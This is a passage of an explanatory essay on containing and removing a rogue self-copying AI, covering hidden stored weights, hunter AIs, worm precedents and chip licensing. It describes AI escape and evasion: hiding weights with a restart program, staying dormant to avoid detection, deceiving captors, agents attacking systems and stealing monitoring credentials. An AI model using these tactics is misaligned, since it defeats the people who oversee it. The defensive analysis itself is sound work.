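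"Resets" seems a little strong. Defenders who had used the time to patch machines and change credentials would be better prepared than before, as OpenAI was after its September pause. But the AI could be too. Gruetzemacher imagines one that, before containment, has hidden its weights on people's devices along with a small program that restarts it when the news suggests restrictions are easing. The AI would then resume knowing how its previous attempt had failed. This scenario is speculative. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that running a large model across scattered devices would be very slow, though storing one is much easier.

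A stored model uses no accelerators, draws no extra power and sends no traffic, so it lacks almost all the signs that help investigators find a running copy. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on an ordinary portable drive. PlugX is again a small-scale precedent. In a statement quoted by Tech News's Newsletter, Sekoia warned that the worm could stay on an unplugged USB drive for a long time, and could live on isolated networks that the researchers couldn't reach. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* reports that the worm cannot be completely eradicated.

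Stored weights do nothing until a program loads and runs them, so investigators can also neutralise copies by removing the programs that could run them. If they remove every such program, and nobody with access to the file wants to run it, a forgotten copy on a disconnected drive is harmless. Investigators have little choice but to work this way with an open-weight model, since thousands of people may have downloaded the same file legitimately. The remaining danger is that someone restarts the model, either deliberately or because they don't know what it did.

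Neutralisation can be much simpler if no AI is trying to survive. In Gruetzemacher's example, several AI agents have fallen into a harmful pattern of coordination, and shutting down the mechanism that connects them may be enough. But an AI that is still running in containment and knows that people plan to delete it may try to deceive or persuade them.

A participant's account of an exercise in Washington shows what can happen if containment comes late. The exercise was based on *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, and the players included well-known AI researchers and former government officials. When an AI openly went rogue, they arranged an international shutdown and unplugged the servers. This took a few months to do properly, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed at the end that it would probably outmanoeuvre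 everyone else, and they considered the game lost.

This account doesn't show how likely such an outcome is. The players decided what the AI could do, and an AI able to outwit governments might well need more accelerators than "a few computers" contain. But the account illustrates a mistake that real governments could make. The players greatly reduced the number of running copies by unplugging the servers, but they started too late to know where all the weights had gone. According to the participant, they had also switched off the other AI systems that might have competed with the rogue one.

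### Deciding that it is gone

Nobody can prove directly that no copies remain, so authorities would have to decide how much evidence is enough to restore service. Suppose inspectors examine 3,000 randomly chosen servers out of a million, using a test that never misses a copy, and find nothing. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the servers have a copy, but nearly 1,000 servers could still have one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single remaining copy, they would have to inspect 950,000 servers.

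Waiting for signs of activity takes less work than searching for copies. If an active copy has a 5% chance each day of doing something that investigators notice, they have a 95% chance of noticing a single survivor within about 60 days. But a stored copy that isn't running does nothing they could notice, however long they wait. The Emotet malware was quiet for months before it returned, and the sinkhole used to count machines infected with the Conficker worm missed those that never contacted it.

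Before concluding that every copy is gone, investigators should therefore find out how the AI got in, close that route, and replace every credential it could have read. They should also compare the copies they removed with independent records, such as logs of where the weights went, to see whether any are unaccounted for. If two search teams using different methods find almost entirely the same copies, few probably remain. If each team finds many that the other missed, there are probably many more that both missed. This method, similar to one biologists use to estimate fish populations, works badly if both teams' searches miss the same kinds of copies.

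Operators can check for surviving copies as they restore systems. Gruetzemacher recommends first restarting systems in a "safe mode", with limited functions and diagnostics running, and suggests building such modes specifically for AI data centres. Operators could reconnect one part of a network and watch it before reconnecting the next. If copies double every three days and monitors would notice 100 of them, a single surviving copy should reach that number in about 20 days. An AI that waited until everything was reconnected before copying itself would go undetected, so operators would also need to be able to disconnect each part again.

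The most thorough option is to treat every machine as compromised and rebuild. Gruetzemacher thinks replacing network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the copies were gone, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage had approached an existential scale. Wiping the machines and reinstalling their software is more realistic, and one large company has done it in a hurry.

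In June 2017, NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread from a hacked Ukrainian accounting program, crippled the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Meanwhile, they processed shipments by hand, and volumes fell by only about 20%. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

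At Maersk's pace of 400 servers a day, rebuilding a million servers would take one team nearly seven years, or 100 teams 25 days. Cloud companies automate reinstallation and could go much faster if the AI hadn't compromised the automation. Maersk also had an easier task because NotPetya visibly wrecked the machines and wasn't designed to evade the people reinstalling them.

Maersk nearly lost its records of who was allowed to use its network. It kept them on about 150 servers that backed up only one another, and the worm wiped all but one. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, that server, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. After an intrusion by a rogue AI, a backup would be useful only if somebody could show that it was made before the AI got in. A hospital that restored last week's backup might reinstall the AI along with its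 patient records, while restoring a backup from six months ago would lose half a year of records.

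## Could another program or AI hunt it down?

Police could remove PlugX and Emotet with a fixed command because neither program reacted to being removed. A rogue AI might react, so defenders may want a pursuer that can also adapt. Vermeer (2025) considers two in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer assumes an extreme emergency in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and catastrophe is imminent. He considers only measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

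### Starving it

The idea of digital vermin comes from Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's, who imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation and going feral. In Vermeer's version, defenders release them on purpose. He compares them to malware that hijacks other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that the vermin's calculations would be useless.

The vermin would need to break into machines and keep running there, including machines the rogue AI had already taken over and perhaps secured against intruders. They would also have to rewrite themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would carry a kill switch so people could get rid of them afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because the AI might discover it and use it against the vermin.

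Vermin processes could severely disrupt legitimate programs too. Suppose a machine is running one hospital program and one copy of the rogue AI, and divides processor time equally among all running processes. Adding eight vermin processes would cut the AI's share from 50% to 10%, but it would cut the hospital program's share by the same amount. The vermin could spare the hospital program only if they could tell it apart from the AI, and in that case they could delete the AI instead. Their main advantage is that they could hinder an AI that nobody knows how to recognise.

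Vermin might do better against a large model that needs 13 accelerators, because filling the memory of just one accelerator could prevent the model from loading. But they would have to be there first, because a copy that is already running has the memory it needs. They would also block a legitimate model in the same way.

### The trouble with a strong hunter

A hunter would need the same skill at breaking in, and it would also have to disrupt or remove an adversary that adapts and has its own computing power. It would have to stay under human control. *L*, the share of legitimate service lost, could be close to zero if the hunter deleted only the rogue AI, but if it made mistakes, it could delete legitimate programs or damage the machines it entered.

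Vermeer thinks AI tools, especially the hunter, are more targeted than the other options in his paper, which are shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. He also thinks the tools are more likely to work, but calls them "highly speculative".

He classes both pursuers as tool AI, narrow systems with little or no freedom to act by themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the need to outmanoeuvre a capable opponent, and Vermeer admits that strength and control may be incompatible. Restrictions that keep the hunter safe could make it too weak to win, but without them it could become a second rogue AI. Gruetzemacher thinks an effective hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

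The faster the target spreads, the more control defenders must give up to the hunter. Suppose a hunter has found 1,000 copies and a person must spend ten minutes checking each one before approving its deletion. Twenty people could do this in a little over eight hours. If the copies double every three days, their number grows by only about 8% in that time, so a closely supervised hunter is fast enough. If they double every hour, 1,000 copies could become more than 256,000, provided they found enough machines. The defenders would then have to let the hunter delete copies without human approval.

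The phrase "as unconstrained as its target" still seems too strong. A rogue AI has to earn or steal money, hide, and survive attempts to shut it down. A hunter needs none of those abilities, because its owners can pay for its machines and would want to be able to switch it off. It might not even need to copy itself, since it could work on infected machines from a data centre.

But a hunter does need to be good at breaking into computers, and recent models have been hardest to control when doing this kind of work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be solving a security test. A hunter would be allowed to attack real systems from the start, so its operators would find it harder to notice when it began attacking the wrong ones.

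### Data centres against scavenged machines

Vermeer gives a reason to think a restricted hunter could still win. Defenders could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on scattered devices and fight those devices' defences.

A hunter with 10,000 H100 accelerators would have at least 250 times the computing power that Anthropic's researchers estimated for a botnet the size of Kimwolf. The hunter could run 769 copies of a model that needs 13 accelerators per copy.

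Extra computing power would decide the matter only if it made the hunter better at hunting. It would probably help the hunter examine many machines at once or search software for flaws. It would help less if the rogue AI were more capable than the hunter, because hundreds of copies of a weaker model might all overlook the same hiding place. If the rogue AI were the best model available, defenders would have to use either a weaker model or another copy of the one they were trying to stop.

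The rogue AI must also be scavenging for hardware, and a copy hidden in a large AI company's cloud account might already have excellent hardware. The hunter has to be able to reach its targets, and no amount of computing power would let it search an unplugged drive. The defenders would also have to divert their accelerators from other uses. An AI company could free up 10,000 of them by pausing its research, with little harm to the public, but taking them from hospitals' AI services would add to *L*.

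An older simulation shows how valuable a large starting force could be. In *White Worms Don't Work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) studied a race between a malicious worm and a "white worm", which somebody releases with supposedly good intentions. Both spread at the same speed among 300,000 vulnerable machines, and the white worm protected any machine it reached first. It typically saved less than 3% of the machines if it started after the malicious worm had infected just 30. If both started at the same moment, it saved only half on average.

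Both worms grow exponentially at the same rate, so the rival's lead of 30 to 1 stays about the same until no vulnerable machines are left, and the white worm gets roughly one machine in 31. But the simulated white worm started from a single machine. One that started from 300 would outnumber its rival ten to one and, by the same arithmetic, reach about 91% of the vulnerable machines first.

This is encouraging for a defender with a data centre, but the malicious worm would still infect the other 9%, about 27,000 machines. Weaver and Ellis point out that attackers routinely fix the vulnerability they used to get in, so the white worm would need another way into those machines. It is therefore easier to protect clean machines before an AI reaches them than to remove it from machines it already controls.

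To win, defenders would also have to launch their worm very quickly, probably automatically. The best worm detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of gave slightly more than one false alarm a day. Defenders can tolerate that rate if each alarm messages an engineer, but not if each one releases a worm.

### Welchia

Somebody released a program much like a hunter in August 2003. The Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows when a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster and then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*. It restarted the computer afterwards, according to OODA Loop. Microsoft said that Welchia didn't always succeed in installing the patch.

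Welchia also did a great deal of damage. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that it nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy computers. The Navy had kept Blaster out of that network by updating its antivirus software to recognise it, so Welchia had nothing to remove there.

The following month, Welchia got into the US State Department's unclassified network. The department isolated the system that checks visa applicants against records of criminals and suspected terrorists, and the system was unavailable from noon until 9 p.m. Consular officers could not issue visas until the checks resumed. InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that the worm was in the visa system, but a department spokeswoman told IT World Canada that it had never reached that system and that the interruption was purely a precaution. If she was right, the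 department interrupted visa service to defend itself against a program that removed malware.

The disruption came mainly from network traffic. Weaver and Ellis blame a fault in the way Welchia searched for new victims, which flooded local networks with messages, while Blaster searched more slowly. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* attributes the disruption to too many computers on the same network trying to download the patch at once. Someone writing a hunter program could fix the faulty search fairly easily, but the rush to download is harder to avoid, because any program that repairs thousands of machines quickly will put a load on the network they share.

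Welchia is an imperfect test because its author may not have meant well. It opened a backdoor on the machines it entered, and Weaver and Ellis conclude that it removed Blaster to get rid of a competitor that made those machines unstable. A government would presumably leave out the backdoor and employ better programmers, but it would have to build its program in an emergency, with little time for testing. Blaster also did not resist removal, as a misaligned AI might.

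### Other people's computers

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks better programming would not solve the problem. His *Benevolent Worms* (2008) argues that people should be able to choose what software they install, stop the installation, remove the software and find out where it is. A worm spreads best when its victims can do none of those things, so giving them that control makes it spread less well. Vermeer finds much the same conflict between a hunter's strength and human control of it.

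Owners may have good reasons to refuse even a useful repair. *Packet anonymity is the problem?*, an April 2004 message to a network operators' mailing list, gives the example of Americans who could not risk losing their computers in the four days before their tax returns were due. The risk is much greater for a hospital. Weaver and Ellis note that a white worm that restarts a critical system could do more harm than an infection that leaves it running.

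They also warn that breaking into somebody else's computer is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the motive. A government could authorise its own hunter, but if the hunter entered a computer in another country, that country's laws would apply. If it did enough damage, that country might treat the intrusion as an act of war.

Court-ordered removals such as the FBI's deletion of PlugX have largely avoided these problems by sending one tested command to machines within a single country. A hunter that chose its own methods and targets would be much harder to describe to a judge. It could check a machine's location before entering it, but then it would have to leave copies of the misaligned AI in other countries alone unless their governments agreed. Vermeer concludes that countries that had planned together could use rapid local and national responses instead of one global intervention.

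### Defence that stays at home

Defensive AI avoids most of the legal trouble if it stays on its owner's network. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and act to contain them. Banks already use such models to spot fraudulent payments within milliseconds. In a power grid, a defensive model could detect unexpected code running at a substation before it damaged the equipment.

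Weaver and Ellis prefer ordinary patch-management software to white worms because it updates only machines whose owners have consented by installing it. It can even be faster than a worm, since it doesn't have to search for those machines.

AI is getting better at writing the patches. Nouri cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found and fixed software flaws automatically. In the final in August 2025, they found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA. But the delay often comes after the patch is written. When Welchia struck, Microsoft's patch had been available for about a month, and the Navy was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, told Route Fifty that he wished the Navy had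 installed the patch two days sooner.

Automated detection can also be fast, but people have been slow to act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its test runs. AISI took up to an hour to respond, and even that might be too slow against models that copy themselves as quickly as those in Palisade's tests. To keep up, a defensive AI would have to isolate a suspicious machine without waiting for approval. An owner can reasonably allow this on its own network, where it can decide in advance which machines are too important to cut off automatically.

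The defensive AI would need extensive access to the systems it protects, which would make it a valuable target. Nouri wants developers to harden these models against tampering and test them as strictly as other national-security systems. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

A bigger weakness is that a digital immune system protects only organisations that install it, and Nouri worries about small utilities, schools and local governments. It wouldn't protect neglected computers like those that still had Conficker after six years. A rogue AI could survive on such machines, and the main argument for a hunter is that it could reach them without the owner's help.

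### After containment

Vermeer presents hunters as a way to halt a rogue AI that is still active. Gruetzemacher objects that containment has to be quick, and a hunter cannot immediately cut an AI off from data centres or networks. He thinks hunters would be more useful for neutralisation, once the AI can no longer spread. Digital vermin might also help then, by revealing where the AI is.

His argument is convincing, and it also implies that the hunter would be easier to control. If containment has stopped the copying, no new copies appear while twenty people spend eight hours approving the deletion of 1,000 existing ones. The hunter needn't copy itself or choose its own targets. This weakens Gruetzemacher's claim that the hunter would have to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI, although a contained AI might still try to deceive the hunter or the people supervising it.

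Gruetzemacher's scale of responses seems to place programs that hunt a misaligned AI at two levels. It lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest measures, which disrupt no more than a single data centre, but a footnote places Vermeer's tools one level higher, alongside restrictions on networks and computing power. The two entries are compatible if the first means an AI that works inside one facility with the owner's agreement and the second means one that moves across other people's systems. Defenders could test the first kind now, on machines they are willing to lose.

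If responders have contained the AI by cutting network connections, a hunter in a distant data centre can't reach the infected machines. Responders could reconnect one part of the network at a time and let the hunter search it, but that risks letting the AI out. They could instead run the hunter on local machines, but it would then lose most of the computing power that was supposed to give it the advantage.

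## Could its computing power be cut off while other services keep running?

Digital vermin would deprive a rogue AI of computing power by using up processor time on every machine they entered, including those in hospitals. Switching off AI accelerators would also cut off its computing power, and should disrupt far fewer people, because large models need these chips and most other software doesn't.

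A large model can run on an ordinary processor, but slowly. A conventional model reads all its weights from memory to produce each token (a word or part of one). If the weights take up one terabyte, an ordinary server that reads half a terabyte a second needs two seconds per token. Thirteen H100 accelerators together read more than 40 terabytes a second and need about a fortieth of a second. Many recent models read only a small part of their weights for each token, so an ordinary server with enough memory can run them at a usable speed. A rogue AI might therefore keep running without accelerators, but it would get far less done.

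Card payments, phone calls and the controls of pumps and power stations mostly run on ordinary processors rather than advanced accelerators, which few companies can make. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A rule about how to design these chips would need only a few companies and governments to cooperate.

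### Where the chips are and who needs them

A few technology companies, mainly in the United States and China, own most of the largest groups of accelerators. Either government could reach many of the chips on its territory by calling a few of these companies. The rest are much harder to find. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that tracking software from Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, though none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some owners also have reason to hide their chips. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

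A list of accelerator owners would still leave out most of the people who need accelerators. A hospital group that uses a model to write triage notes may own none. If the accelerators were cut off, the group's computers would keep running, but the model would stop writing notes.

Some dependence on accelerators is harder to see. Suppose a payment company uses them only to screen transactions for fraud. If the accelerators stop, its software might approve payments under older rules and let through some extra fraud. Or it might keep waiting for the fraud check and hold up every payment, even though the payment system itself runs on ordinary processors. The company may not know which will happen until it tries turning the accelerators off.

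There is little public data on how many essential services would fail in this way. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* lists JPMorganChase and the software companies SAP and Salesforce among the supporters of Nvidia's new security platform for AI agents. This suggests that large institutions expect agents to do important work, though it doesn't mean that a bank's payments depend on accelerators today. The argument that cutting off accelerators would leave most other services running is probably sound for now, but it will weaken as agents take on that work.

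### From one customer to a whole country

Suppose a rogue AI has 100 copies, each running on 13 accelerators. Forty copies are in one stolen cloud account, and another 30 are elsewhere in the same cluster (a group of accelerators with fast links between them). Twenty more are elsewhere in the building, eight elsewhere in the country, and two abroad.

| Measure | Copies stopped (*R*) | Legitimate work that stops | What can keep running | Rough time to stop | Rough time to restart |
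|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one cloud customer | 40% | That customer's | Other customers on the same building, power feed and network | Minutes | Minutes |
| Stop the cluster | 70% | All AI work on the cluster | Other clusters and ordinary servers on the same building and power feed | Minutes to an hour | Hours |
| Close the data centre | 90% | Everything in the building | Other buildings on the same grid and network | Minutes if abrupt, hours if orderly | A day or more |
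| Halt all accelerators in the country | 98% | All domestic AI services | Ordinary servers, even in the same buildings | Days | Days to weeks |

The times are estimates for a well-prepared operator that already knows what to cut off. OpenAI needed ten days in July to shut down every copy it identified on its own machines.

A cloud provider can suspend a customer by ending its jobs and refusing new ones. The provider should also lock the customer's stored files, which may include the AI's weights. A data centre's landlord can similarly remove an entire company. In April 2026 a data centre in Malaysia ended its contract with Megaspeed, a company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling, and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If half of that power reached the chips, it could run nearly 50,000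 H100s. The case shows that a very large tenant can be removed, but not that it can be done within minutes.

Operators can stop a cluster through the software that assigns its jobs, or cut the power rack by rack. One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system holds 72 GPUs, enough for five of the rogue AI's copies. The system also encrypts data moving between its chips, so customers can verify their security without trusting the cloud provider, according to VentureBeat. This helps a bank protect private data, but it also makes it harder for the provider to see that a customer is running a rogue model. The provider could still cut the power, but it would have less idea which racks to choose.

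Shutting down the whole building is usually excessive, because the operator can switch off the accelerators and leave the ordinary servers on. A full shutdown makes sense if the AI has taken over the management software, since the operator then can't trust a report that the accelerators are off.

An abrupt cut loses any unsaved work. A training run that saves its progress every 30 minutes would lose 15 minutes of work on average. A cut also erases the chips' memory, which investigators may want to examine. An orderly stop avoids both losses but gives the AI time to react. If responders can block the network first, they can save the evidence without letting the AI reach outside systems.

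Restarting takes longer because every copy of a legitimate model has to reload its weights. One terabyte takes about eight minutes to load at two gigabytes a second. If 1,000 copies share storage that can deliver 100 gigabytes a second in total, loading them all takes almost three hours. Operators would also have to check each machine before reconnecting it, which would probably take much longer.

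No country has a single switch for all its accelerators, so a national halt would mean ordering every owner to turn theirs off. In the example, the halt would still leave two copies abroad. If those doubled every three days, there would be 100 again in about 17 days, but they could not spread back to the country's accelerators while those were off.

### A chip that needs permission to run

All of these measures require help from whoever runs the machines. A government might want one that works when the owner refuses, has lost control, or can't be found. The best-known proposal is CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. CNAS was mainly interested in enforcing export controls, but the same mechanism could deny computing power to a rogue AI. It is a licence that expires, and it could work like this:

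1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and stores a public key in it. The licensing authority, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The authority writes a licence that names the chip and an expiry date, and signs it with the private key.
3. A security module in the chip uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine, then checks the chip's identity and the date.
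4. The chip runs if everything matches. The owner fetches a new licence before the old one expires.
5. If the licence lapses, the module blocks the chip until it receives a valid one.

To turn a chip off, the authority only has to stop signing licences for it. It doesn't have to send a command, so the method works on a chip that nobody can find or contact. The method also depends on a reliable clock, because an owner who could set the date back could keep using an old licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore requires one for any rule that depends on time.

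The main weakness is that cutting off the chips this way is slow. If licences last 90 days and expire on evenly spread dates, half the chips will still be running 45 days after the authority stops signing new ones. An AI that doubles its number of copies every three days could double 15 times in that period if it found enough machines.

With daily licences, every chip would stop within 24 hours if the authority refused to renew them, but a technical fault at the authority would be much more dangerous. If each chip renewed only when its licence ran out, an outage as long as the one at AWS in October 2025 would stop about 60% of them. If chips renewed every hour instead, they would always have at least 23 hours left and would keep running through the outage, but they would also run for at least 23 hours after the authority refused to renew them.

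This trade-off is unavoidable if withholding a renewal is the only way to stop a chip, because the chip receives no renewal whether the authority has refused one or something has broken down. The authority could also send a signed order to stop, but an AI that controlled the machine's network connection could block it. So an expiring licence is poorly suited to emergencies, but better at making sure that chips nobody could reach eventually stop.

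A basic licence also permits or blocks everything running on a chip, whether that is a rogue AI or a hospital's scan reader. If the authority knows which chips hold the rogue AI, it can let only those chips' licences lapse. If it doesn't, it could refuse all renewals and restore licences as inspectors check each owner's machines, but that would still be a national shutdown.

### Rules for what a chip may do

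A more ambitious proposal would let the hardware distinguish between kinds of work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can check what the accelerator is doing and enforce rules about it. Depending on the design, the authority to update those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

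A rule could require a licence only for computations above a certain size. A small model that reads hospital scans could then keep running after the authority had blocked large models. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a category of workloads that the chip would always allow, with a permission nobody could revoke. Both would lower *L*, the share of legitimate service lost, if the guarantee processor could recognise the permitted work and a rogue AI couldn't disguise itself as that work.

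The guarantee processor could also encrypt a model's weights before they left the device, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. This seems more useful against a rogue AI than the licence. An AI that copied the encrypted file to a hacked server couldn't use it, and no hospital would have to lose its accelerators. But encryption protects only models that have stayed on such devices from the start, so it does nothing about open-weight models.

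Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might block its accelerator if nobody had installed an update for, say, three months. The authority could shorten this interval in a crisis, but the change would reach a chip only through an update, so an owner could refuse the update and keep using the chip until the old deadline. To prevent this, the authority would have to shorten the interval before the crisis.

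### What companies already sell

Nvidia's Sentry, launched on September 28, 2026, is the nearest commercial product, but it isn't a licence and doesn't switch off accelerators. It runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In the set-up NVIDIA (2026) describes, the agent runs on an ordinary processor, and BlueField-4 sits on the agent's only path to the model. Sentry checks each request against the operator's rules. It also inspects the memory the agent runs in for signs of tampering with the software.

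Nvidia says Sentry can cut an agent off in milliseconds if it detects a violation. The model keeps serving everyone else, so *L* should be almost zero. If the separation works as intended, an agent that has taken over the server's main processor still can't switch Sentry off, which makes Sentry an improvement on a monitor that runs beside the agent.

The milliseconds figure covers only the last step. In July, most of OpenAI's delay came before anyone realised what the agents were doing, and some of the agents had left messages on a server they were allowed to use. Sentry would have helped only if its rules had treated those messages as a violation. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* likewise describes Sentry's reliability as an open question that depends on its rules and how well it recognises bad behaviour. Sentry also can't protect machines that don't have it, and an AI trying to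 copy itself would have plenty of those to choose from.

Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, shows data-centre operators where their GPUs are and how hard they are working. This could help responders decide which data centre to call. The software can't disable a chip or change what the chip does (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). It was optional at launch, but Nvidia now says that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to install it.

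| System | Status in late 2026 | Who controls it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Launched September 2026 | The data centre's operator | One agent's access to models, tools and data |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | The operator, with location checks for US audits | Nothing |
| Expiring chip licence (CNAS) | Proposed in 2024 | A manufacturer or regulator | A whole chip |
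| Flexible guarantees (Petrie and colleagues) | Proposed in 2025 | Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states | A whole chip, or certain kinds of work |

CNAS notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features these proposals need. An iPhone uses them to refuse unauthorised apps, and some companies sell hardware that needs a licence to operate. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could develop what is missing in 18 months to four years, with security against physical tampering as the hardest part.

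### What US law would require

In early December 2026, no US law required a remote off switch in AI chips. The bill closest to passing, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop smuggling and wouldn't require one either. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier version that would have required the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including a kill switch.

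By June the sponsors had moved away from that idea. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed that exported AI chips have some way to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. Regular warehouse audits could be enough. The text specifies that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch. It also excludes chips inside the United States and chips not meant for AI data centres.

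In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the Act becomes law, it should give the government a better idea of where exported chips are, but no new way to turn them off.

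The AI Kill Switch Act is more relevant, but it makes developers responsible for maintaining an off switch, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* explains. That would help stop an AI running on its developer's machines but do little to stop one that had moved to other machines.

### What an emergency shutdown needs

In a 2025 paper on halting dangerous AI, Barnett and colleagues say that authorities in an emergency would need to find the hardware the AI was running on, slow the AI's spread, and have a last-resort way to shut it down. Systems such as stock markets and power grids would also need circuit breakers to keep a failure in one place from setting off others.

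The paper grades the readiness of many of the tools these emergency measures rely on, though not of the measures themselves. Inspecting data centres and restricting chips at the level of the data centre are both graded "high", meaning that no technological hurdles remain. Moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres is graded "medium". Location tracking built into chips and hardware that enforces rules are both graded "low", meaning there is no working prototype. Nvidia has since developed software that estimates a chip's location partly from delays in network signals, but customers install it themselves, so the grade for built-in tracking probably still stands.

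Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether it is technically possible to shut down an AI that has spread widely across personal computers. But if the AI is confined to data centres, a government can prepare to shut it down without waiting for new chips. It mostly needs an accurate list of data centres and someone at each one who has practised switching off the accelerators.

Their plan for a world that acts late begins with such an emergency shutdown, followed by long-term monitoring of computing power. The authorities could then keep the chips off or allow work they had verified. Allowing verified work would gradually restore legitimate services, but verifying what a chip is doing is one of the least developed parts of the plan.

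### Arguments against licensed chips

The most obvious problem is the chips that companies have already sold. CNAS suggests using firmware updates to add an early version of the licence to some exported chips, but owners who object may not install them. Growth in the supply of new chips would help more. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, two years after every new chip began to need a licence, older chips would supply only about a tenth of the total. But manufacturers would first need 18 months to four years to develop the licence, and a rogue AI would have good reason to look for the older chips.

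Owners might also tamper with the hardware. Commercial security features don't usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. Petrie and colleagues propose that the enclosure erase the chip's secret keys, and perhaps destroy the chip, if anyone tries to open it. Another design puts thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, so that disabling one achieves little.

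Physical tampering is a bigger problem for export controls than for stopping a rogue AI, because the AI would need to recruit somebody with access to the machine. It would be more likely to look for a flaw in the licensing software. One flaw could unlock every chip of the same design, and AI agents have become good at finding flaws. This is a strong reason to let outsiders inspect the code, which Petrie and colleagues already want.

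Licensing is much less effective against models that run on personal computers. CNAS would apply it mainly to data-centre chips, and Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer machines unless dangerous models have already spread to them or need very little computing power. Smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B already fit on home computers, although the most capable ones are usually said to be too large. Extending licences to every gaming computer would be far more intrusive and would probably still miss many. Licensing therefore gives temporary protection against large models, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly small ones improve.

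Governments could abuse the power to switch off chips. A country that controlled the licences could threaten a rival's industry or a neighbour's hospitals. Many foreign customers saw in June how quickly an American order could cut them off from Fable 5. CNAS replies that a licence doesn't require secret monitoring or a back door. In a later primer (2024), CNAS acknowledges that hardware mechanisms can be desirable or undesirable, and gives the security chip in Apple's phones as an example of a desirable one. Better design can limit abuse, but it won't reassure a country that has no say in who gets a licence.

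One remedy is to divide the authority among five parties, any three of which can renew a licence. One or two governments couldn't then stop anyone's chips by refusing to sign. The drawback is that in an emergency, three parties would have to agree to refuse while the AI was still running.

The same arrangement helps with the last objection, that the licence system would attract attackers. An attacker could steal the signing key to keep a rogue AI's chips running, or stop everyone else's by disabling the signing service or sending out a false update. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that no single weakness should be able to shut down a system. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device for which the US government would have held spare keys. A researcher found a way around the chip's safeguards, and the government eventually abandoned it.

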